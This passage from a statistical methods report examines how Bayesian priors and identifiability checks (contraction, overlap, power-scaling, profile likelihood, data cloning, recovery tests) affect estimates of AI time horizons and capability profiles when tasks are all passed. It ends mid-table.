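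The data are still useful despite these results. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) distinguishes models in which no bounded confidence set is possible from models in which no test can do better than chance, and finds that the first problem arises under weaker conditions. After five passes, an analyst can firmly reject a horizon of 4 hours but still be unable to set an upper bound on the horizon.

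A Bayesian analyst with a proper prior always gets a finite 95% credible interval, so by the same theorems that interval cannot have 95% coverage at every true horizon. Its coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior. If true horizons were drawn from the prior, 95% of such intervals would contain the true one, and horizons with zero prior probability would not affect that average. For example, the prior that stopped at 1,000 hours gave an interval from 30 to 944 hours. A system with a true horizon of 5,000 hours would pass all five tasks 98% of the time, and the interval would miss its true horizon every time it did. The calculation is correct, but the upper end of 944 hours comes from the decision to stop the prior at 1,000.

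### No prior is neutral

Choosing a flat prior does not avoid the problem, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Between 1 and 1,000 hours, a prior flat in hours puts 90% of its probability above 100 hours, because 900 of the 999 hours in the range lie there. A prior flat in the logarithm of hours gives equal probability to 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 hours, so it puts 33% above 100 hours.

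Success rates offer another scale. An analyst could say that, before the test, any success rate on 16-hour tasks from 0% to 100% was equally probable. With the slope at 1 this amounts to a prior on the horizon, with half its probability below 16 hours and 14% above 100. The five passes then lead to three different answers:

| Prior flat in | Probability above 100 hours, before | Probability above 100 hours, after | Posterior median |
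|---|---|---|---|
| hours, from 1 to 1,000 | 90% | 97% | 574 hours |
| log hours, from 1 to 1,000 | 33% | 81% | 289 hours |
| success rate on 16-hour tasks | 14% | 59% | 131 hours |

The data bring these analysts closer together on whether the horizon exceeds 100 hours, but leave a larger gap between them at higher values. The analyst with a prior flat in hours raises the probability of a horizon above 500 hours from 50% to 58%, and the one with a prior flat in log hours raises it from 10% to 29%.

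Log hours seem a more natural scale than hours because time horizons have grown roughly exponentially and METR's curve depends on ratios of task lengths. But this argument relies on knowledge about AI systems, so a prior based on it is informative. It also doesn't determine where to set the upper limit, and that choice affected the five-task estimate more than the change from hours to log hours did.

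### Default priors for a perfect score

Many people who fit these curves use their software's default prior instead of choosing one. Statisticians developed such defaults partly because perfect results are common. In logistic regression, the method behind METR's curve, this problem is called separation. It occurs when some combination of the predictors perfectly predicts success and failure, which makes the best-fitting coefficient infinite.

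*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from American election surveys. None of the Black respondents in the 1964 survey supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the best-fitting coefficient for race was minus infinity. The statistical program R still printed a finite estimate and standard error, but both depended on how many iterations it ran before it stopped.

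Gelman and colleagues propose a prior based on how large effects usually are. A change of 5 in the log-odds takes a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%, and larger changes are rare in practice. They rescale each numerical input to a standard deviation of 0.5, then give each coefficient a Cauchy prior (a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails) with center 0 and scale 2.5. The intercept gets a wider prior, with scale 10. When the only unknown is a single success rate, the prior with scale 2.5 has nearly the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the data.

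An older remedy is the penalty David Firth introduced in 1993, which is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior. For a single success rate, this is the same as adding half a success and half a failure. Five passes out of five become 5.5 out of 6, which is 92%, or odds of 11 to 1. With the slope at 1, the horizon is then 11 × 16 = 176 hours.

Test theory has the same difficulty with a student who answers every question correctly. In an item response model, the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Programs commonly report a finite one by assuming that abilities in the population follow a bell curve, which pulls the perfect scorer back toward the average. How far back depends on the assumed spread. For the five tasks, suppose the average system has a horizon of 16 hours and measure ability on the log-odds scale. These defaults then give the following best single estimates after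 five passes:

| Default | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Bell curve of abilities, standard deviation 1 | 52 hours |
| Bell curve of abilities, standard deviation 2 | 134 hours |
| Firth's penalty | 176 hours |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 184 hours |
| Cauchy prior, scale 10 | 1,100 hours |

The default that Gelman and colleagues recommend includes both Cauchy priors, one for coefficients and one for intercepts. An analyst who applied the wrong one to the horizon would be off by a factor of six and could not detect the error from the data.

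The shape of the prior's tails matters even when the best estimates agree. A normal prior with the same center as the Cauchy and a standard deviation of 2.5 gives a best estimate of 187 hours, close to the Cauchy's 184. But the upper end of the 95% credible interval is about 8,700 hours with the normal and about 10⁴⁷ hours with the Cauchy, far longer than the age of the universe. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015), which focuses on separation, describes heavier tails as more appealing than the normal when an analyst wants a weakly informative prior. When the likelihood is flat at the top, however, the data don't reduce the upper tail, so the posterior keeps it at nearly full weight.

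Under Firth's penalty, a system that passes all n tasks of length t gets an estimate of (2n + 1)·t. The same system would get 44 hours from five 4-hour tasks, 176 hours from five 16-hour tasks and 336 hours from ten 16-hour tasks. Some dependence on the test is reasonable, because passing more tasks or longer ones is better evidence, but here the estimate depends only on the number and length of the tasks that the testers chose.

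The rescaling that Gelman and colleagues recommend has a similar effect on the slope. If the logarithms of the task lengths have a standard deviation of 1, the prior for β has a scale of 1.25, and if their standard deviation is 2.5, the scale is 0.5. Adding very short and very long tasks to a suite therefore changes the prior for the slope before any system has attempted them. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their prior depends on the data, and defend this on the grounds that a variable's range carries information about its likely effect. That makes sense for age or income in a survey, but the range of tasks in an AI evaluation depends a good deal on what its makers had the resources to build.

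Defaults still make sense in ordinary use. For the 1964 election, the alternative was an infinite coefficient or an arbitrary finite one, and the default stabilized that estimate while leaving those for the other elections essentially unchanged. Gelman and colleagues also fitted models to part of each dataset in a collection and predicted the rest, and the Cauchy priors did better than the existing normal and Laplace ones. In an experiment with twenty animals and four doses of a toxin, the default reduced the estimated effect of the dose from 10.2 to 5.4. Gelman and colleagues argue that such a large change "simply confirms how weak the information is" behind the original estimate, and they describe the default as a placeholder to which users can add real prior knowledge.

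Defending a default prior by how well it predicts is much less convincing for a threshold beyond the hardest task, because testing a prior by prediction measures its accuracy on cases like those in the data. A horizon of 184 hours implies a 92% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 1,100 hours implies 99%. Finding out which default predicts better would take many more 16-hour tasks, and the answer would still depend on the slope. The default is based on experience of how strongly ordinary variables affect ordinary outcomes, which gives no particular reason to expect a horizon near 184 hours.

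Test theory's bell-curve prior is easier to justify when the perfect scorer is one student among hundreds than when it is an AI system. The other students' results show how widely abilities vary, and a student from the same class probably falls within that range. The AI system that passes every task is usually the newest and most capable one available. Pulling its estimate toward the average of older systems assumes that it resembles them, but evaluators test it to find out how far it exceeds them.

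## Checks that compare the prior with the posterior

If there are only five tasks and one unknown parameter, an analyst can work out by hand how much of an estimate comes from the prior. Models with dozens of parameters need numerical checks, most of which compare the posterior with the prior. These checks measure different things, and an estimate that comes mostly from the prior can pass several of them.

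### Overlap, contraction and divergence

The overlap is the area that lies under both the prior density and the posterior density:

overlap = ∫ min{p(θ), p(θ | y)} dθ.

The overlap between the prior and the posterior is 100% when the two distributions are identical and 0% when they share no values. To compute it, the analyst smooths posterior draws into a curve and measures the area this curve shares with the prior. *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* describes a guideline that Garrett and Zeger used in 2000, which counts a parameter as weakly identifiable if the overlap exceeds 35%. The guideline has only been tried with uniform priors, and the cutoff would be hard to calibrate for other priors.

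Posterior contraction measures how much of the prior variance the data remove:

contraction = 1 − Var(θ | y) / Var(θ).

Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, recommend it as a simple diagnostic, since it needs only draws from the two distributions. On simulated data, where the analyst knows the true value, it is often combined with a z-score:

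z = (posterior mean − true value) / posterior standard deviation.

The analyst simulates many datasets, fits each one and plots z against contraction. When contraction is high, z values mostly between −2 and 2 mean that the model recovers the parameter, while large z values in either direction mean that the posterior is narrow but centred far from the true value. If contraction is low and z is small, the estimates mostly reflect the prior, and they are about right only because the simulated true values were drawn from the same prior.

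The Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior is

D = ∫ p(θ | y) · ln[p(θ | y) / p(θ)] dθ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is the posterior average of the log ratio of posterior density to prior density. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect differences that contraction misses. Bürkner and colleagues illustrate this with a posterior that has the same variance as its prior but different tails. However, calculating the divergence requires the densities themselves, which are harder to obtain than draws.

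The normal-distribution examples from the start of the report, with a prior mean of 2 and an observed average of 5, show how these measures differ. As before, τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error of the data.

| Case | Overlap | Contraction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data (τ = 1, s = 3) | 88% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Good data (τ = 1, s = 0.3) | 3% | 0.92 | 4.58 |
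| Good data, very confident prior (τ = 0.1, s = 0.3) | 12% | 0.10 | 4.50 |

In these examples, contraction equals w, the weight on the data. The bottom row is prior-dominated, with 90% of the weight on the prior, yet its overlap of 12% is well below the 35% guideline and its divergence is almost the same as in the row above. This happens because the very confident prior is so narrow that a shift of 0.3 in the estimate puts most of the posterior outside it. Overlap and divergence measure how far the analyst's beliefs moved relative to how firm they were, not how much of the answer came from the data.

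Overlap can also make the data look less useful than they were. If the data are as precise as the prior and agree with it perfectly, they supply half the weight in the posterior, but the prior and posterior still overlap by 83%.

### Müller's derivative

Contraction gets all three rows right because it is directly related to how the estimate responds to the prior. Müller (2012), in *Measuring prior sensitivity and prior informativeness in large Bayesian models*, calculates how far the posterior mean moves when the prior mean shifts slightly. For a single parameter the answer is

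d(posterior mean) / d(prior mean) = Var(θ | y) / Var(θ),

or one minus the contraction. With s = 3 this is 0.90, which is how far the estimate moved earlier when m rose from 2 to 3. An analyst can read it off a single fit, without trying a second prior.

If the prior isn't normal, there are several ways to shift its mean. Müller multiplies the prior density by an exponential function of θ, which tilts it toward higher or lower values. Raising the mean of a gamma prior while holding its variance fixed can lower the posterior mean when the data favor large values, though this method might seem more natural.

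With several parameters the derivative becomes a matrix,

J = Σ₁ Σ₀⁻¹,

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the prior and posterior covariance matrices. Each row of J gives the response of one parameter's estimate to the prior means of all the parameters. These cross-effects are what a comparison of one parameter's prior and posterior leaves out.

In slides on the same work, Müller gives an example with two measurements, one of θ₁ and one of θ₂, that share a large error with a standard deviation of 10. The shared error cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other, so the data determine θ₁ − θ₂ to within about 0.2 but contain almost no information about θ₁ alone. Give θ₁ a prior standard deviation of 1. Its contraction then depends on the prior for θ₂:

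| Prior standard deviation of θ₂ | Contraction of θ₁ |
|---|---|
| unlimited | 1% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 95% |

The data and the prior for θ₁ are the same in all three rows. A confident prior for θ₂ fixes θ₁ through the difference between the two parameters, but an analyst who looked only at θ₁ would attribute the estimate to the data rather than to that prior.

Müller therefore proposes a second measure, called prior informativeness, which takes the other parameters' priors into account:

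PI = 1 − v′Σ₀v / [v′Σ₀(Σ₀ − Σ₁)⁻¹Σ₀v].

Here v is a vector that picks out the quantity of interest. If all the distributions are normal, PI reduces to s²/(τ² + s²), the weight on the prior, where s is the standard error the data alone would give with every other parameter unknown. PI is 0.99 for θ₁ in all three rows. In the earlier example where the data showed only the sum a + b, PI is 1 for a, even at the prior correlation that produced a contraction of 95%.

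The correction can be large in practice. Müller applies it to a model of the US economy with 36 estimated parameters, one of which describes how rarely wages adjust. The standard deviation of this parameter was 0.10 in the prior and 0.066 in the posterior. Its PI is 0.75, whereas the variance ratio of 0.43 would suggest that the prior contributed less than half of the information.

Both measures describe small shifts of the prior mean. They don't test how the estimate depends on the shape of the prior's tail or on where the prior ends, which mattered most in the five-task example.

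### Power-scaling

Another approach strengthens or weakens the whole prior by raising it to a power α, and then does the same to the likelihood:

p(θ)^α · p(y | θ) and p(θ) · p(y | θ)^α.

Each product is rescaled to a total of one. Setting α = 2 halves the variance of a normal prior, while squaring the likelihood is equivalent to counting every observation twice. The R package priorsense estimates the altered posteriors without refitting the model. It reweights the existing posterior draws, using the weight p(θ)^(α−1) when scaling the prior, and smooths the largest weights so that a few draws don't dominate the result. It then measures how much the altered posteriors differ from the original.

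In the example with poor data, doubling the power of the prior cuts the posterior standard deviation from 0.95 to 0.69, while doubling the power of the likelihood cuts it only to 0.90. A posterior that responds to the prior but hardly at all to the likelihood is based on little data. With the very confident prior, doubling the power of the prior shifts the estimate by 1.5 posterior standard deviations, and doubling the power of the likelihood shifts it by 2.6. Large shifts from both changes indicate that the prior and the data conflict. Power-scaling therefore distinguishes the two cases, although both have a contraction of 0.10.

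Power-scaling cannot detect sensitivity to a uniform prior, because a uniform prior raised to any power is the same uniform prior. It therefore shows no sensitivity to the equal prior on the five candidate horizons, even though adding a sixth candidate to that prior cut the probability of a 1,024-hour horizon by about a third. Power-scaling does show sensitivity to the halving prior. With α = 2, the probability of 1,024 hours drops from 23% to 8%.

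### Refitting under other priors

The most direct check is to refit the model with a different prior and see whether the reported number changes. This can reveal any kind of dependence on the prior, including on its tails and endpoints, provided the analyst thinks to vary them. *Sensitivity Analysis for Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Roos, Martins and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual practice as informal, with repeated refits under ad hoc changes to the prior.

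One reason analysts try so few alternative priors is that a complicated model may take hours to fit. *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit* (2024) saves time by reusing the draws from one fit, which allows a much broader comparison. The general idea is to weight each draw by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. But reweighting cannot add new draws. If the original prior for the horizon stopped at 1,000 hours, no draw lies above 1,000, so the analyst has to refit the model to see what would happen under a prior that extends to 10,000.

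A poor choice of alternative priors can make a fragile result look robust. Suppose an analyst fits the five passes with a prior flat in log hours from 1 to 1,000, then checks the result with a prior flat in hours over the same range. The upper end of the 95% credible interval moves only from 944 to 979 hours because both priors stop at 1,000. If the first prior extends to 10,000, the upper end rises nearly tenfold.

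Widening every prior at once, a common shortcut, can fail in a similar way. Müller notes that in models with many parameters, widening all the priors may barely change an estimate that depends heavily on them, because only particular combinations of changes reveal the dependence. The alternative priors should therefore be ones a knowledgeable critic could defend, and they should differ in whatever the data do not determine.

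### Checking the quantity to be reported

For the five passes, the checks disagree about which of the two analyses learned more from the data:

| Check | Equal prior | Halving prior |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 58% | 29% |
| Divergence | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| Contraction, horizon in log hours | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Contraction, horizon in hours | −0.18 | −3.1 |
| Overlap, 256 against 1,024 hours only | 94% | 95% |

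By the 35% guideline, the horizon is weakly identified under the equal prior but not under the halving prior, even though the likelihood is the same. Most of the halving prior's probability was on the short horizons that the five passes nearly ruled out, so the posterior shifted most of it to longer horizons.

Contraction in log hours ranks the two analyses in the opposite order. In hours, contraction is negative for both, because the passes moved probability from short horizons, which are close together, to long ones, which are far apart. Under the halving prior, the posterior variance in hours is about four times the prior variance, so by Müller's formula each hour added to the prior mean adds about 4.1 hours to the posterior mean. Unlike contraction, overlap and divergence are the same on any scale.

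The bottom row compares the prior and posterior probabilities given that the horizon is one of the two longest, 256 or 1,024 hours. The two sets of probabilities overlap by 94% or 95%, so the passes barely changed the odds between these horizons. The halving prior meets the guideline overall because the data were informative about short horizons, but the odds between 256 and 1,024 hours come almost entirely from the prior. Of the divergence of 1.33 under the halving prior, less than 0.004 comes from learning which of the two longest horizons is right.

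A check should therefore target the quantity the analyst intends to report. The five passes are good evidence under either prior that the horizon exceeds 16 hours. If the report also gives an upper limit, an expected horizon or the probability of a very long horizon, each needs its own check, because a parameter can pass a check overall even if the data did not inform its upper tail.

### Why calibration is not enough

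Simulation-based calibration checks whether software computes the posterior correctly. The analyst draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and has the software produce a set of posterior draws. The rank of the true value is the number of draws below it. If the software is correct, every rank occurs about equally often over many repetitions.

Suppose a bug makes the software ignore the data and return draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so it and the draws are independent samples from the same distribution. The true value is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the draws, and the faulty software passes the check.

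One remedy is to rank something that depends on both the data and the parameter, such as the likelihood. For each simulated dataset, the analyst compares the likelihood at the true value with the likelihood at each draw. If the software does not use the data, the true value will tend to fit better than the draws. In the normal example with s = 0.3, the true value would fit better than a random draw from the prior 87% of the time, compared with 50% for correct software. With s = 3, the figure would be only 57%, so finding the bug would take more simulations.

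Even this version tests only the computation. When the data are uninformative, the correct posterior is close to the prior, and the software should pass because its credible intervals still have the right coverage on average over the prior. An analyst who always reported the prior would be perfectly calibrated in such simulations but would never learn anything. Bürkner and colleagues therefore call for judging models by sharpness as well as calibration, so that among equally well-calibrated models, one prefers the model with narrower intervals.

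### Capability profiles of AI systems

A recent study estimating several AI capabilities at once shows what these checks can and cannot detect. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimates eight capabilities, such as language and planning, for six systems from Google and OpenAI. Two language models rated each of 19,535 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each capability. For each capability, the statistical model subtracts the question's demand from the system's capability to get a margin. It then predicts success from the margins, giving the smallest the most weight, plus an intercept that is the same for every question.

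Each capability is measured on a logarithmic scale and has a normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.8. A posterior standard deviation still near 0.8 would mean that the questions had provided almost no information about that capability. For all six systems, the posterior standard deviations are smaller, ranging from 0.12 (a contraction of 0.98) to 0.52 (a contraction of 0.58).

Prunty and colleagues did use contraction to find a problem while designing the model. They simulated 20 systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities. When they gave all the margins equal weight, the capability for integrating and controlling information had a contraction of only 0.39. Every question requires this capability, so its effect was hard to separate from the effects of the others. Giving more weight to the smallest margins raised the contraction to 0.77.

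Contraction was much less useful for detecting a problem with the intercept. A system's capabilities and its intercept can offset each other, like a and b in the earlier sum. If each system has its own intercept, the data therefore show its relative strengths and weaknesses but not its overall level. In the simulations, the correlation between true and estimated levels was only 0.12, even though contraction was at least 0.71 for every capability.

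Each capability has a prior variance of 0.64, but the average of eight independent capabilities has a prior variance of 0.08. If the data revealed all the differences between capabilities but nothing about their average, each capability would have a posterior variance of 0.08 and therefore a contraction of 1 − 0.08/0.64, or 0.875. A reader who saw only a table of these eight high contractions could not tell that the average level came from the prior.

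Prunty and colleagues solved this by estimating one intercept for all the systems together. The correlation between true and estimated overall levels rose to 0.98, while the lowest contraction rose only from 0.71 to 0.81. The work aimed to judge how suitable each system is for various workplace tasks, and the rank correlation between true and estimated suitability rose from 0.14 to 0.91. Comparing true and estimated levels across simulated systems exposed the original problem, which simulation-based calibration would not have done because a posterior that takes the level from the prior is the correct one for that model. With the shared intercept, levels are relative to the other systems in the analysis, and Prunty and colleagues warn against comparing them across separately fitted groups.

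The recovery test did not cover the top of the scale, because the simulated systems were drawn from the prior and none had a capability above 4.6. For five of the six real systems, the estimate for semantic memory, the recall of facts, is between 5.7 and 6.3. The prior probability of a value above 5.7 was about 0.04%, so the prior and the data conflict strongly. The estimates are also well above the level of the hardest questions. No question reached level 5 on any capability, and only about 7% of those that required semantic memory reached level 4. As with the five passes, questions that far below a capability provide little evidence of how much higher it is.

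Contraction can be high even when the data give only a lower limit, so the contraction of between 0.74 and 0.79 for these five estimates doesn't by itself show that the data determined them well. Suppose the data ruled out every value below 5 and fitted all higher values equally well. The posterior would be the part of the prior above 5, with a standard deviation of 0.24 and a contraction of 0.91. It would be narrow because the tail of a bell curve falls quickly. The upper end of its 95% interval would be 5.9, but with a prior standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 0.8, the same data would put the upper end at 7.5.

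## Checks that examine the likelihood alone

The checks so far compare a posterior with a prior, so their results can change when the prior does. The likelihood does not depend on the prior, and an analyst can examine it directly to see which values the data rule out. One of these checks can find a problem before anyone collects data.

### Counting redundant parameters

A model has redundant parameters if its likelihood depends on fewer quantities than it has parameters, as when two parameters a and b affect the likelihood only through their sum. Redundancy is hard to spot in a large model, but Catchpole, Morgan and Viallefont (2002), in *Solving problems in parameter redundancy using computer algebra*, describe an algebraic test that often works. The analyst differentiates the model's predictions with respect to each parameter, puts the derivatives in a matrix and finds its rank, the number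 of linearly independent rows. If the rank is below the number of parameters, the model has redundant parameters.

In METR's curve, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are β(ln h − ln t). The derivative with respect to ln h is β, and the derivative with respect to β is ln h − ln t. If all five tasks take 16 hours, every task gives the same pair of derivatives, so the matrix of derivatives has rank 1 although the curve has two parameters. For example, a horizon h of 256 hours with a slope β of 1 and a horizon of 64 hours with a slope of 2 both predict a 94% success rate on these tasks.

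Catchpole, Morgan and Freeman (1998), in *Estimation in parameter-redundant models*, use the null space of the same matrix to find which combinations of parameters the data can still determine. The null space consists of the directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the predictions. Here the only estimable combination is β(ln h − ln 16), the log-odds of success on a 16-hour task.

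Adding one 4-hour task raises the rank to 2, so the model is no longer redundant. But the two pairs of values above predict success rates of 98.5% and 99.6% on the new task, and telling them apart with any confidence would take several hundred such tasks. A model can therefore pass the rank check even when its parameters' effects on the predictions differ too little to detect.

### Fisher information

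Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to curve at a given parameter value. Its inverse is approximately the variance of the estimate. With the slope fixed at 1, five 16-hour tasks carry information 5p(1 − p) about ln h, where p is the chance of passing one task. The standard error of ln h is one over the square root of this, and exponentiating it gives the standard error as a factor by which to multiply or divide the horizon:

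| True horizon | Chance of passing each task | Information from five tasks | Standard error, as a factor | 16-hour tasks needed for a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 1.25 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 256 hours | 94% | 0.28 | 6.7 | 38 |
| 1,024 hours | 98% | 0.08 | 38 | 138 |

The information is greatest when p is one half, which happens when the tasks are as long as the system's horizon. An evaluator can calculate the information for any planned suite and any assumed horizon.

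After the test, Fisher information is less useful because it describes the likelihood near a single point. Five passes put the best-fitting horizon at infinity, where the information is zero. Cole (2017) explains in lecture slides that a redundant model's information matrix is singular, which leaves the standard errors undefined, but that analysts rarely know the exact matrix and typically approximate the standard errors. Rounding in the approximation can then make them appear finite. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call the Fisher information matrix misleading for nonlinear models and recommend the profile likelihood instead.

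### Profile likelihood

To profile the horizon, an analyst fixes h at some value, finds the slope that fits best with that h, and records the resulting likelihood. Repeating this over a range of h gives the profile likelihood curve. The profile needs no prior because it uses only the best slope at each h, whereas the integrated likelihood averages over slopes. The 95% confidence interval usually consists of every h for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from the maximum is at most 3.84.

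Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, use the shape of this curve to diagnose two problems. A completely flat profile indicates that the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, meaning that the model and the type of data do not identify it. If the profile has a peak but never drops below the cutoff on one or both sides, the parameter is practically non-identifiable. This is close to weak identification, but it is defined by the confidence interval. *Reading tree leaves*, a review of methods for inferring how species arise and die out, avoids the term "practically non-identifiable" because it only means that the data contain little information.

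Raue and colleagues tested the method on a model of a signaling pathway in cells. The profile for one parameter, the rate at which a protein complex enters the nucleus, gave a lower limit but no upper one. The standard method, based on the curvature at the peak, gave the same lower limit and an upper limit about four times the best estimate. That upper limit was an artifact of approximating the likelihood by a parabola, which always falls on both sides of its peak.

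Four other parameters in the model had flat profiles because the experiment measured concentrations only in arbitrary units. The curvature method gave them finite intervals more than 60 orders of magnitude wide. Raue and colleagues then added two hypothetical measurements, one of an absolute concentration and one of the fraction of the protein that had formed pairs. These measurements made the four parameters structurally identifiable and gave the nuclear import rate an upper limit.

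For the five passes with the slope fixed at 1, the cutoff of 3.84 allows every horizon above about 34 hours. When the slope is free, the profile becomes a step at 16 hours, and the interval starts there and has no upper limit.

The limit of 34 hours is only approximate. The 3.84 cutoff comes from a chi-square distribution, which describes the drop in log-likelihood well when the data are plentiful and the likelihood has a roughly parabolic peak at a finite value. Here the likelihood keeps rising as the horizon grows, and five tasks can produce only six different scores. A system with a horizon just under 34 hours has about a 15% chance of passing all five tasks, and whenever it does, the interval excludes its true horizon. Very low scores also lead to misses, which brings the total miss rate for such a system to about 18% instead of the nominal 5%.

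The exact one-sided test, which gave the earlier limit of 19.5 hours, avoids the approximation. In *Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone*, Feller, Greif and colleagues (2018) build confidence sets in a similar way for a harder problem. They simulate the distribution of results at each candidate value instead of using a standard cutoff.

Profile intervals also have an advantage over default priors because, as Wieland and colleagues point out, they do not depend on the parameter's scale. The lower limit is the same whether the analyst works in hours or log hours.

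### Data cloning

Data cloning uses Bayesian software to study the likelihood. The analyst copies the dataset K times, treats the copies as independent experiments and computes the posterior, which is proportional to

p(y | θ)^K · p(θ).

Data cloning copies the data K times, which raises the likelihood to the power K, as in the likelihood half of power-scaling but with K in the tens or hundreds. If the data determine the parameter, the likelihood eventually overwhelms the prior, so the posterior mean approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate and the posterior variance shrinks like 1/K. If many values fit equally well, copying the data cannot separate them. The posterior then approaches the prior restricted to those values, and its variance stops shrinking. *Estimability and Likelihood Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Data Cloning* (Lele, Nadeem and Schmuland, 2010) developed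 this way of testing whether the data determine a parameter.

Peacock, Krkošek and colleagues (2016), in *Study design and parameter estimability for spatial and temporal ecological models*, used data cloning to plan surveys of young wild salmon that could separate sea lice from a salmon farm from those from wild sources. The original survey had sixteen sites, some of them on the stretch of the migration route before the farm. When they moved three of those sites closer to the others and kept the number of fish the same, the variances for both sources no longer fell to zero as copies of the data were added, so the number of fish could not make up for poorly placed sites.

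The five passes, with the slope at 1, show why an analyst should not rely on the variance alone. The priors here are flat in log hours from 1 hour up to the stated limit:

| Copies of the data | Posterior median, prior up to 1,000 hours | Variance in log hours relative to one copy, same prior | Posterior median, prior up to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 hours | 1 | 1,060 hours |
| 10 | 654 hours | 0.18 | 3,060 hours |
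| 100 | 926 hours | 0.01 | 6,590 hours |

With 100 copies, the variance is 1% of its original value, as it would be for a well-determined parameter. But here the variance has fallen because the posterior has concentrated at the edge of the prior. The medians under the two priors also move further apart as the number of copies increases, when they should converge.

Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, propose a test that would catch this. They run the procedure with several very different priors, check that adding more copies of the data no longer changes the estimates, and then test whether the estimates still differ between priors. In one example, a model of nylon production, they used four priors and up to 1,000 copies, and deliberately worked in a region where two of the reaction parameters have almost no effect. The estimates of those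 two parameters depended on the prior (p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁹), but the other four estimates did not.

The first step would already fail for the five passes because the median keeps rising with K. Any prior that allows longer horizons would let the median rise further.

Data cloning has limits even when the variance shrinks as expected. *Assessing Ecosystem State Space Models* (2021) found it effective for judging which parameters the data could determine, but warned that it cannot guarantee that the estimates have converged to the true values. This limit is unavoidable because the copies repeat whatever was unusual about the original data.

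### Precision as the sample grows

One can simulate new datasets of increasing size instead of repeating the same sample, as Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2013) do for models of whole economies in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*. The posterior precision (one over the posterior variance) of an identified parameter grows in proportion to the sample size T, while that of an unidentified or weakly identified parameter grows more slowly.

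The a + b example shows what this check adds. When a and b had a prior correlation of 0.9, the contraction of a was 95% even though the data could never separate it from b. With n observations of the sum, each with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior precisions are:

| Observations | Precision of a + b | Precision of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 100.3 | 19.1 |
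| 1,000 | 1,000.3 | 19.9 |

The precision of *a* levels off at 20, which is set entirely by the prior. With one observation, *a* appears better measured than the sum, so the check needs a wide range of sample sizes. It adds little work for a researcher who already has a working model. *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE models* (Chadha and Shibayama, 2018) notes that it takes no extra programming, only artificial data and repeated estimation.

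For a time horizon of 1,024 hours with a known slope, precision grows in proportion to the number of 16-hour tasks once there are enough of them. But each task adds only 0.015 to the precision, so the amount of growth matters as well as whether it is proportional.

More data may also fail to help because each new observation is less informative than the last. *Posterior Means and Precisions of the Coefficients in Linear Models* (Pesaran and Smith, 2017) studies a regression with two predictors whose correlation approaches 1 (or −1) as the sample grows. The data identify both coefficients at any finite sample size. But each coefficient's posterior mean still depends on the prior means however large the sample becomes, and it converges to a random quantity instead of the true value.

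How strong this sensitivity is depends on λ², which compares the independent variation in the second predictor, added up over the whole sample, with the noise in the outcome. Suppose the predictors have the same scale and a correlation approaching 1, and the coefficients have independent priors with precision 1. In a very large sample, raising the prior mean of the first coefficient by 1 then raises its posterior mean by

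1 / (λ² + 2).

This is 0.25 when λ² = 2 and 0.5 when the predictors are identical (λ² = 0). The prior's influence disappears only if λ² keeps growing with the sample size.

Pesaran and Smith therefore propose estimating λ² on longer and longer samples and checking whether it rises in proportion to sample size. They tried this on monthly US stock returns from 1871 to 2017, using the dividend yields of the previous two months as predictors. Apart from a brief period after the 1929 crash, the estimate divided by the number of observations fell as the sample grew, which suggests that the two coefficients are weakly identified even with almost 150 years of data.

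A task suite could have the same problem. If developers kept adding tasks whose lengths were ever closer to 16 hours, the suite could grow without limit while the information about the slope stayed bounded.

### Recovering known values

A test on simulated data with known parameter values revealed the intercept problem in the capability profiles. The same kind of test shows the limits of the five 16-hour tasks. In simulations of two systems with horizons of 256 and 1,024 hours, both will usually pass all five tasks. Whenever they do, any method based on these results must give them the same estimate, despite the fourfold difference in their horizons.

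Recovery tests can reveal failures in models that pass the algebraic test. Feller and colleagues study a job-training trial in which the control group mixes people who would have attended the training with people who would not, and nobody knows who is who. They want to estimate the average outcome of each type. In the simplest version of their model, the data identify both averages, and according to standard theory, maximum likelihood should work well.

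In simulations where the two averages were close, the best fit often made them exactly equal. In other simulated datasets, the likelihood had two peaks, and choosing the higher one typically identified the larger average no more often than chance. Feller and colleagues found similar problems with posterior means and medians under some default priors, so switching to Bayesian software would not have solved them.

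A recovery test covers only the values that someone chose to simulate. Bürkner and colleagues warn that if those values are unrealistic, the analyst may learn almost nothing from the simulations. One remedy is to draw the true values from a distribution that covers the plausible range, but an analyst who draws horizons only up to 64 hours will still learn nothing about systems with horizons of 1,024 hours. The model must also be fitted separately to each simulated dataset, which takes a lot of computing time when the model is slow to fit.

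### Costs and blind spots

| Check | Work required | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
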